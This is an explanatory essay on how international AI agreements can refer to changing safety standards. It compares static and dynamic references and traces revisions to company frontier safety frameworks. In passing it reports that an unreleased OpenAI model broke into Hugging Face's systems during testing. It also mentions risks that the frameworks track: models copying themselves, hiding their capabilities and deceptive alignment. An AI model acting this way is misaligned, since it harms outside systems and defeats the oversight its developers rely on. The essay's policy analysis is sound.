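# Referring to Changing AI Safety Standards in International Agreements

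## What it means for an agreement to refer to an outside text

On 9 November 2026, the leaders of nine countries and the chief executives of nine AI companies signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, a short statement on how governments and developers should handle frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day. The official text, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists the countries as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and the companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Press counts differ, and BetaKit counted six countries and ten companies in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The declaration remains open to new signatures,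 which probably explains some of the difference.

The declaration's signatories promise, among other things, to "ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". The declaration refers to standards that others maintain instead of setting them out itself, and anyone who tries to trace the reference quickly runs into difficulty.

The Paris wording leaves open which standards the signatories meant. October 2026 alone produced two candidates, both described by the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin in *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). On 14 October the European Commission cited EN 18286:2026 in the EU's Official Journal. It is the first harmonised standard under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and covers quality management by providers of high-risk systems. Two days later three US agencies published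 ten voluntary practices for dealing with incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI. Neither clearly fits the Paris wording. The Commission is not a national authority, though a French or Finnish regulator could presumably "recognize" a standard that the Commission has cited. Use of EN 18286 is also voluntary under EU law, so it is unclear whether a promise of "strict compliance" would oblige a signatory to follow it. The American practices come from national agencies, but the United States did not sign, and voluntary practices may not count as a standard.

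The declaration also gives no date for any standard, whereas the name EN 18286:2026 includes the year. The signatories may have meant the standards that existed on 9 November, or whatever standards apply when a company trains its next model. The second reading fits the rest of the text better, since the signatories ask for technical standards that "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities".

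On that reading, though, each national authority can change what the promise requires, so the nine governments could end up with nine different sets of standards. If a British authority drops one of its testing requirements in 2027, a company that then skips the test in Britain still keeps the promise, and France and Japan have no say. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

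Drafters can give an outside text legal effect in an agreement by naming it instead of copying it out, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. The outside document is the referenced text, and its author is the company, agency or standards body that writes it and can change it. The technique is useful because diplomats seldom know how to write a protocol for testing an AI model, and the specialists who do know keep revising theirs. But unless the drafters say otherwise, it also lets somebody outside the agreement change what the agreement requires.

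### Three ways to write the same sentence

Suppose that a body called the Testing Institute publishes a Model Testing Standard, with a first edition dated 1 March 2027. Both the institute and the standard are invented. A group of governments wants a treaty that makes developers follow the standard. The negotiators could write a static reference, which fixes one dated edition:

> Each Party shall ensure that developers in its territory test every frontier model before release in accordance with the Model Testing Standard, edition of 1 March 2027.

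They could write a dynamic reference, which follows whatever edition is current:

> Each Party shall ensure that developers in its territory test every frontier model before release in accordance with the Model Testing Standard, in the edition current at the time of the test.

Or they could write an approved-version reference, which follows the author's changes only after a body of the treaty's own has accepted them:

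> Each Party shall ensure that developers in its territory test every frontier model before release in accordance with the latest edition of the Model Testing Standard that the Conference of the Parties has approved.

The three do not differ until the institute publishes a second edition. Suppose it does so in March 2028, adding a test of whether a model can copy itself onto other computers and dropping an older test on chemical weapons.

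Under the static sentence, neither change affects the treaty. Developers must keep running the chemical weapons test and need not run the self-copying test, even if every specialist by then thinks it essential. Under the dynamic sentence, both changes bind the parties as soon as the second edition becomes current, although no government has agreed to either. Under the approved-version sentence, the first edition stays in force until the conference meets and decides. This keeps the governments in control, but changes take longer, and if the governments cannot agree, the first edition stays in force indefinitely.

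The Paris sentence is closest to a dynamic reference, though it is looser than the invented example. It describes the kind of authority whose standards count, without giving a title or a specific author.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

How much this matters depends on whether the agreement is a treaty. A treaty is a written agreement under international law between states, or between states and international organisations. It binds only those that have consented to it.

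A state usually consents to a treaty in two steps. Its representative signs the text to signal support, and the state later ratifies it, becoming a party with full legal duties. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on why the first AI treaty has stalled, lists what can come between the two: a parliamentary vote, consultation among ministries, a check against existing law and the preparation of new national rules. Signature alone obliges a state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that contains the general rules on treaties.

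The kind of reference starts to matter at ratification. A parliament voting on the static sentence above can read the 2027 edition and know what it is accepting. If the sentence is dynamic, the parliament is also accepting editions that nobody has written yet.

To change a treaty, the parties normally have to negotiate again, and each of them has to ratify the amendment. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, an amendment does not bind a party that has not joined it, so for years some parties may be bound by the old text and others by the new one.

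Drafters have long looked for ways to update a treaty's technical details without going through the full amendment process. One way is to put the material likely to go out of date first, such as lists, limits and test methods, in an annex, which is an attachment that forms part of the treaty. The treaty can then set an easier procedure for changing the annex than for changing the main text. One such procedure is tacit acceptance, in which a change binds the parties unless enough of them object by a deadline.

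Easier procedures need a treaty body to run them. This is a conference, council or committee through which the parties take decisions, such as the Conference of the Parties in the third invented sentence. The Council of Europe's AI convention provides for a body of the same name. According to Portfolio, this conference would interpret the convention and monitor how states carry it out, and over time it could develop shared expectations of what the convention requires. It would not be a court or have the power to impose sanctions.

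Governments can sign or endorse a political declaration without ratification by parliament, and it creates no legal duty. The Paris text is such a declaration, and critics objected to its lack of legal force. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* that there was nothing wrong with the contents, but that voluntary standards without regulators to follow up on them had not worked before and would not work now. Libnanews noted that the French presidency's announcement contained no timetable or sanctions.

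The weak form is convenient for drafters because the declaration creates no legal duty, so its open reference raises no problem of consent. If a national authority rewrites its standards, no state acquires an obligation that its parliament never saw, and a signatory that dislikes the new standards risks embarrassment at most. The weak form also allowed companies to sign alongside presidents. Companies cannot ordinarily become parties to a treaty, so a treaty would apply to Anthropic or Mistral AI only through the governments that ratified it. If a treaty used the Paris sentence unchanged, states' legal obligations would depend on which standards it referred to, and as of what date.

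### The AI agreements of December 2026

Very few AI agreements have legal force. The most important one that does is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature on 5 September 2024. The convention had 21 signatories by June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), which calls it the first legally binding international treaty of its kind.

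The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is so far binding only in form. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, followed by a three-month waiting period, as LexBlog explains. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's status list for the convention showed only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the required three. The lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio reports, calls the result "expressive hard law". Governments get credit for backing a binding treaty before its institutions have started work.

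The EU attached to its ratification a declaration that refers to an outside text. In the declaration, which the Dutch Treaty Database reproduces, the EU undertakes to apply the convention to private companies by implementing the AI Act, which it cites by number and by its date of 13 June 2024. The EU wrote that act and can amend it. The declaration has no wording on whether later amendments count, so the other parties would have to decide for themselves whether a weaker AI Act still satisfied the undertaking.

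At least one binding treaty that deals with AI is in force. The Kensington Treaty between Britain and Germany provides for closer cooperation in defence, the economy, quantum technology, AI and space, according to Report's *Британия и ФРГ ратифицировали договор о сотрудничестве в обороне и ИИ* (2026).

Twenty-nine states signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and the number of signatories later reached 38, as the Russian business site Клерк.ру reported in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). The article gives 26 November 2026 as the date of entry into force, but the Russian government's decree accepting the agreement took effect on the same day, so the date may apply only to the decree. The article's list of WAICO's tasks includes exchanging experience and technology, aligning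 national strategies, running joint research and education projects, and bringing AI into industry and medicine, but not safety requirements for frontier models.

Nearly everything else is voluntary. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) gives as examples UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the UN's Global Digital Compact, and the AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The White House Accord, which AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is also voluntary.

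On 22 September 2026, twenty countries, including Canada, Germany and South Africa, called on UN members to look into a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments whenever AI models cross certain capability thresholds. On the same day, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejects any global scheme to control AI, as Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*. Such an institution, which is still only a proposal, could write a referenced text or approve new editions of it.

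### Treaties and AI models change at different speeds

Treaties can take a long time to enter into force even when nobody is obstructing them. Britain and Germany signed the Kensington Treaty in July 2025, and it entered into force about fifteen months later, on 8 October 2026. The OECD's convention against the bribery of foreign officials took fourteen months, from December 1997 to February 1999. Joining an existing treaty can take nearly as long. Ukraine was invited to join the OECD convention in December 2025 and completed its accession on 5 December 2026, after passing two national laws, according to Infokava's *Ukraine joins the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention* (2026). Parliament was due to consider the second law in June and passed it in November.

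The Council of Europe launched the process for its AI convention in spring 2022. If the four missing ratifications all arrived before the end of December 2026, including three from member states, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027, two years and seven months after it opened for signature. The Council's earlier convention on data protection opened for signature in January 1981 and entered into force in 1985. A protocol to modernise that convention, adopted in 2018, needs its own ratifications. These few examples cannot yield a reliable average, but allowing one to three years for a treaty or an ordinary amendment is not too pessimistic.

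AI developers work on a different schedule. In the twelve months after the AI convention opened for signature, OpenAI released o1, o3 and GPT-5, and Anthropic revised its safety framework three times. The framework is Anthropic's published policy on which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous and how it will respond to them.

Proposals for AI treaties already allow for this. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed existing proposals and found that most would regulate any model whose training takes more than a set amount of computation. The suggested thresholds run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, so the highest is ten thousand times the lowest. Any threshold the parties chose would soon start to become outdated, because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computation, and dangerous models would begin to fall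 below it.

The Council of Europe convention avoids the problem by staying general. Hoxtell describes its text as principles-based and technology-neutral, and sees this as a reason it should last. Broad principles do remain applicable as technology changes, but an engineer cannot work out from a duty to respect human rights and democracy which tests to run before releasing a model. Civil society groups also warned during the negotiations that the treaty could become a statement of principles with little binding force.

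An agreement that specifies tests or thresholds needs a way to revise them. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose proposal Scholefield and colleagues review, would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to reconsider the threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two researchers on the regulation of computing power, argue for revisions as often as every couple of months. If each revision had to be ratified, and ratification took as long as it did for the Kensington Treaty, about seven more revisions would be due before the first took effect.

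## Which safety texts could be referred to, and who can change them

If a treaty's requirements need revising every few months, the treaty could refer to a text that is already updated that often. AI developers, national agencies, the European Commission and the international standards organisations all maintain documents on AI safety. They wrote these documents for other purposes, so a treaty drafter has to check whether a text is suitable for creating legal duties before deciding how to word the reference.

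### Six tests for a referenced text

The verbs matter most, because a treaty can only enforce duties that the text states as duties. An inspector can check whether a company has published a report every six months as promised, but a company that "aims to improve" its security has complied as long as it tried. Company frameworks mix firm promises with aims. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), promises a public report on the risks of the company's models every three to six months. It also promises a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

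The author should also number or date each edition, publish it and keep the old ones available. Otherwise nobody can establish later which duties applied when a company trained a model. A web address alone is not enough, because the page can change. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced version 3.0 of Google's framework in a post on 22 September 2025, and Google updated the same post on 17 April 2026, when version 3.1 came out. A treaty that cited the address would have referred to different text before and after the update.

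The procedure for changing the text should be public, including who proposes a change, who approves it, and how much time passes before it takes effect. The parties to the treaty should have at least a right to comment on changes, and preferably a vote. Everyone who has to obey the text should be able to read it without paying, and charging for it also raises copyright problems in national law.

Finally, the organization that writes the text should be likely to last. Inflection AI was one of sixteen companies that promised in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. Two months earlier, it had lost its chief executive and most of its staff to Microsoft. If the organization behind a dynamically referenced text disappears, the updates stop and no one has authority to resume them.

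### Public standards and codes

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is free, and NIST plans a formal review with public input by 2028. But its use is voluntary, and organisations may choose which of its listed outcomes to pursue. Other governments can comment on a revision like any member of the public, while the US government can change the content for its own reasons. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

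NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. CAISI's guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models is closer to what a frontier treaty needs, though the January 2025 text was still a draft and consisted of recommendations. CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and its name and mission changed in June 2025, so a treaty that had named the institute as an author would have needed updating within two years.

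A more demanding American text may come out of the voluntary White House Accord of 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls (a company's checks on its own staff and systems) are due by 31 January 2027. A drafter who wants to refer to these standards should wait to see what they require and who will maintain them.

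Chinese national standards state duties. Each has a number and a year, with the prefix GB if it is mandatory and GB/T if it is recommended. GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, contains security requirements for generative AI services. It deals mostly with training data and with outputs that Chinese law forbids, so it would add little to a treaty about biological weapons or loss of control over AI. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, covers those dangers in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 2.0 in September 2025. However, the framework is guidance, and foreign governments have no vote on either text.

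The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI is the public text that deals most directly with frontier safety. Independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security commit to evaluating their most capable models for severe risks, deciding in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and reporting serious incidents. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they meet the AI Act's binding obligations. Under the act, the Commission's AI Office encourages and facilitates revisions, and member states take part through a board of their representatives. Canada and Japan, for example, would have no seat on that board even if a treaty made the code binding on them.

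ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, develop AI standards through a joint committee on which each country can have one member. Their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001:2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and checks with which an organisation governs its use of AI. A copy costs about 200 Swiss francs. A draft international standard generally passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. ISO reviews each standard at least every five years. Treaty parties can influence the text only indirectly, because the national members are often private bodies, as in the United States and Britain, and need not follow their governments' instructions.

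| Text | Duties stated as duties | Numbered public editions | Known procedure for change | A say for the parties | Free access | Author likely to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | In part; many goals and judgement calls | Yes | Varies by company | No | Yes | Uncertain |
| NIST and CAISI documents | No; voluntary outcomes and advice | Yes | Yes, with public comment | United States only | Yes | NIST yes, CAISI less certain |
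| Controls under the White House Accord | Due 31 January 2027 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Chinese national standards | Yes, in GB and GB/T texts | Yes | Yes | China only | Mostly, in Chinese | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories | Dated, without a number | In outline | EU members only | Yes | Yes |
| ISO/IEC standards | Yes | Yes | Yes, by vote | Through national standards bodies | No | Yes |

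The table covers only the form of the texts, and those with the best form do not offer the most on frontier models. ISO/IEC 42001 passes nearly every test in the table, yet a company could be certified under it without checking whether its model helps people make weapons, because the standard leaves each organisation to assess its own risks. Company frameworks do badly on several of the tests, but they are tempting to drafters because they contain the detail that the ISO standard lacks.

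### Each developer's own framework, or one framework for all

A treaty could refer to company frameworks in two very different ways. An own-framework clause holds each developer to the text that it wrote itself:

> Each Party shall ensure that every frontier developer in its territory publishes a safety framework and complies with it.

A named-framework clause holds every developer to one company's text:

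> Each Party shall ensure that every frontier developer in its territory complies with the current edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

Either way, a state makes the promise. In a 2011 advisory opinion, the Seabed Disputes Chamber, an international court for disputes over deep-sea mining, treated a duty to "ensure" that private companies behave in a certain way as a duty to make serious efforts through law and enforcement, not to guarantee the result. A state with no law on safety frameworks would therefore breach both clauses, but a state with a well-enforced law probably would not, even if one company broke it.

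Under the own-framework clause, the state promises to make companies follow safety frameworks they write themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea of such frameworks to 2023, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, introduced it. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks with thresholds above which they would consider a risk intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and can change them, and there is no body to decide whether a company has kept the promise. METR later counted twelve developers with published frameworks.

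California turned the same idea into law when the governor approved the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains. These developers must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

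SB 53's rules on changing a framework are lenient. The company must review the text at least once a year, and if it makes a "material modification" it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, points out that the law does not define the term. A company can therefore change its duties before explaining why, and it initially decides whether a change is large enough to need explaining. If it deletes a promise to test whether its models can copy themselves, then once the deletion takes effect California can no longer punish it for skipping the test, only for failing to explain the deletion. Similarly, if a state bound by the own-framework clause deleted such a promise, the other parties could complain but could not call the deletion a breach.

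The EU code narrows this gap by prescribing what a framework must contain. Its signatories still write their own, but they have to cover listed risks, include a version number and a record of changes with every update, and give the AI Office the new text within five business days. A treaty could likewise add a list of minimum contents to the own-framework clause. States would then be promising minimum contents as well as consistency.

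Drafters also have to name the right document, because the big developers now keep two. OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to show how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU code. Its older Preparedness Framework goes beyond the legal requirements and remains the basis of its internal decisions. The contents page of the newer framework lists a section on how OpenAI updates and approves the text. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its policy. If a treaty required only "a safety framework", a company could offer the less demanding of its two texts.

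The named-framework clause would give states a common standard, but it would also let one company write rules for its competitors. Britain would be promising that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, follows a document that the board of Anthropic, a San Francisco company, can rewrite. Anthropic could add a requirement that it already met and its rivals did not, or drop one that had become inconvenient. Even a company with no bad intent writes its framework around its own circumstances. For example, since July 2026 Anthropic has had to share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, which a developer with a staff of 150 could not do.

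Part of Anthropic's policy would also become circular if it applied to every developer. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, it undertakes to match or exceed their overall level of protection. Each company's duty would then depend on what the others were already doing, and if they all started low, the commitment would not require any particular level of protection.

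### How three companies have revised their frameworks

Anthropic has published nine editions of its safety policy since 19 September 2023, and five of them took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. If a parliament had begun debating a treaty on 1 February 2026 using the edition then in effect, that edition would have been five versions out of date by a vote in mid-July.

The first edition relied on if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic would apply a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

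The second edition, in October 2024, tightened some rules and loosened others. Anthropic added a threshold for models that can significantly speed up AI research and brought in outside experts to comment on its assessments. It also lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly. A model's ability to replicate itself now triggered further evaluation instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days late.

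Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025. In March it added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced states develop weapons of mass destruction, and dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May, the month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders, such as expert employees bent on stealing a model, from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard has to stop. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question hardly depended on theft by employees. That may be right, but a treaty party relying on the standard would have wanted to hear the argument before the change.

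The edition of 24 February 2026 rewrote the whole policy and dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer commits to following the recommendations unilaterally. It still commits to delaying development in narrower circumstances, for example when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own. Other parts became stricter. Anthropic must now publish the regular risk reports, and must submit them to outside reviewers if they cover highly capable models and omit information that matters for judging the risk.

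Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the public case for action. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for a single company to achieve. Semafor reported that an executive had told *TIME*, more bluntly, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

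The four later editions mostly clarified the text, though some made substantive changes. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who elect a majority of the board, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. All staff with regular clearance had been entitled to fully unredacted reports, but in July Anthropic limited this to a smaller group. It also redefined its threshold for automated AI research twice, in April and July, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

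Of the three companies, Anthropic has the clearest published procedure for changing its policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose a revision, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. It announced the February rewrite on the day it took effect.

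OpenAI has revised its Preparedness Framework less often, publishing the first edition in December 2023 and the second on 15 April 2025. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

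Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the second edition had new categories for models that could replicate themselves or conceal their abilities. But according to the framework's own notes on the change, self-replication had belonged to a fully tracked category called Model Autonomy, and OpenAI moved it to a list of research topics, where the main duty is to study it further. Nuclear and radiological risks are on the same list. OpenAI also stopped evaluating models for persuasiveness and said it would deal with political manipulation through its terms of service.

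Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards. Some of that difference is relabelling, since the 2023 edition measured risk after safeguards. The clause on competitors was a real change. It lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. These limits are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

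OpenAI announced the second edition of its framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated the same day as the edition. It said it updated the framework because models capable of serious harm were approaching and because faster releases called for tests it could repeat quickly. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on safeguards and on updates to the framework. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations on safeguards, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

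On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, which would produce a third edition (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the two events behind the decision. During testing, one unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Another, Astra, appeared to have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought the framework, most of which dated from 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building.

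In August OpenAI made a new form of monitoring mandatory for the training of its most capable models. It accepted using about 20% more computation and aimed for an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, reports that the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes further rules, including a review before a model moves from research to use by staff. By then, a static reference to the April 2025 edition would have missed much of what OpenAI required of itself.

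Google DeepMind lists four editions of its Frontier Safety Framework, dated 17 May 2024, 4 February 2025, 22 September 2025 and 17 April 2026. Their coverage has generally widened. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists the original domains as autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* reports that the second edition added measures against deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that its developers did not intend. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported that the third extended the framework to models that could manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale and expanded Google's oversight of models used inside the company.

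Version 3.1, dated April 2026, raised the security standard for models open to misuse to cover insiders and well-funded criminal groups. It also added a governance section, which the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises as thin because most decisions still rest on internal judgement, with little outside accountability. Google has given general reasons for its revisions, such as the need to keep ahead of emerging risks and the advice of outside experts. It published versions 3.0 and 3.1 on the dates shown in the documents.

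In the second edition of its framework, Google also warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. All three companies have thus at some point made part of their safety promises conditional on what their rivals do. If a state promised to enforce such a text, its obligation would vary with the conduct of companies in other countries.

### The case for and against company texts

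The developers who write these frameworks see their models before anyone else does, including models that are never made public. They also write faster than any public body. Anthropic issued all five of its 2026 editions within about nineteen weeks, while an ISO standard usually takes years to draft. Developers also learn from each other. OpenAI acknowledged in its second edition that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had influenced its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Treaty negotiators who ignored this work would have to repeat much of it.

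Company frameworks have also affected decisions. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on Astra until it had stronger safeguards, as its framework required. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. Anthropic says its own policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. These are the companies' own accounts, but the delay to Astra was costly and public, so it is fairly good evidence that a framework can restrain the company that wrote it.

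There was also evidence on the other side that month. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told reporters, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A framework that takes effect when a developer recognises a dangerous capability does not help if the developer fails to recognise it. The Astra case also raises a question of interpretation, because the framework calls for a "halt" to development at the Critical threshold, while Axios described a slowdown, ordered when OpenAI had only preliminary evidence. The two may well be consistent, but under a treaty somebody other than OpenAI would have to be able to decide whether they are.

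A more basic objection to the February 2026 rewrite concerns trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks the old strategy of making specific commitments was itself a mistake. Anthropic broke no rule, since it had always called its policy voluntary and open to revision. That makes matters worse for a treaty drafter, because Anthropic removed the most important promise in the best-known framework through the proper procedure.

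Anthropic's explanation offers some support for a treaty. The company dropped the pause commitment largely because its rivals had made no equivalent promise, and a treaty that bound every major developer to the same requirement would remove that reason. Risk would still be hard to measure. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests for biological weapons risk, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests were not strong enough to show that it was high, and newer models arrived before the slower laboratory studies had finished. Governments that adopted Anthropic's thresholds would face the same uncertainty and would have to appoint someone to settle doubtful cases.

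The most useful part of Anthropic's policy for a treaty is probably its recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic no longer promises to follow alone. They ask any "frontier developer" to make a strong argument that, for instance, its models will not make small groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks the best arrangement would have third parties decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. Negotiators could copy the recommendations into the treaty, change "should" to "shall" and name the body that judges the arguments. Because the treaty would contain the text instead of referring to it, nothing Anthropic published afterwards would change the parties' obligations to each other.

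## Whether states can bind themselves to versions not yet written

International law lets states agree in advance to follow changes that others will make to a text, as long as the treaty shows that they meant to. States can therefore consent to a dynamic reference even though its future versions have not been written. Their negotiators will know less about what they are agreeing to than if they had copied a company's recommendations into the treaty.

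The UN Charter is the most familiar case. Under Article 25, members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions, so a state that joined in 1945 accepted sanctions that the Council would devise decades later. Most members have no seat on the Council when it votes. But the Council is one of the Charter's own bodies, whereas the author of a referenced text is usually outside the treaty. The closest precedent for relying on an outside author is a trade dispute about regional jets.

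### Brazil's aircraft credits

Around 2000, Brazil and Canada were competing to sell small passenger jets. A Brazilian government programme called PROEX paid part of the interest on airlines' loans to buy planes from the Brazilian manufacturer Embraer. The World Trade Organization (WTO) had twice ruled that these payments broke its agreement on subsidies, and in December 2000 it authorised Canada to retaliate by up to C$344.2 million a year. Brazil revised the programme that month. Canada complained again, and a three-member WTO panel published its findings in July 2001 as *Brazil – Export Financing Programme for Aircraft* (2001).

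Brazil based part of its defence on an exemption in the subsidies agreement, which prohibits export subsidies but exempts export credits that follow the interest-rate rules of a certain "international undertaking". The agreement identifies this undertaking only by description, as one to which at least twelve of the agreement's original members belonged on 1 January 1979, or "a successor undertaking which has been adopted by those original Members". Both sides accepted that this meant the Arrangement on export credits, an informal agreement that a group of mostly rich states runs at the OECD. A country outside the group, such as Brazil, could also use the exemption if it applied the interest-rate rules in practice.

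The group had revised the Arrangement several times. The 1992 edition was current when the subsidies agreement entered into force on 1 January 1995, and another edition followed in 1998. The panel therefore had to decide whether the clause's reference was static or dynamic.

Brazil's first argument for the 1992 edition was grammatical. In its main submission, in the WTO's *Submissions of Brazil* (2001), it reasoned that negotiators who wanted to cover future editions would have written "will be adopted" or "may be adopted", and that "has been adopted" therefore had to mean adopted by 1995.

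Brazil's larger objection was that, on Canada's reading, the Arrangement's 23 participants could change the rights of about 141 WTO members. The WTO has a demanding amendment procedure, and an amendment that alters members' rights and obligations generally binds only those that accept it. Brazil thought it absurd to suppose that the members had set up this procedure and then given a few rich states "carte blanche" to bypass it. It conceded that states may agree to be bound by a future treaty, but argued that they must do so explicitly.

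Brazil's submission also gave the example of spare parts. The 1992 edition limited government support for them only in its section on large aircraft. In 1998, two years after the dispute had begun, the participants extended the limit to regional jets, and Brazil complained that nobody had notified it or the WTO. Brazil warned that the participants could forbid interest support for regional jets altogether in the same way.

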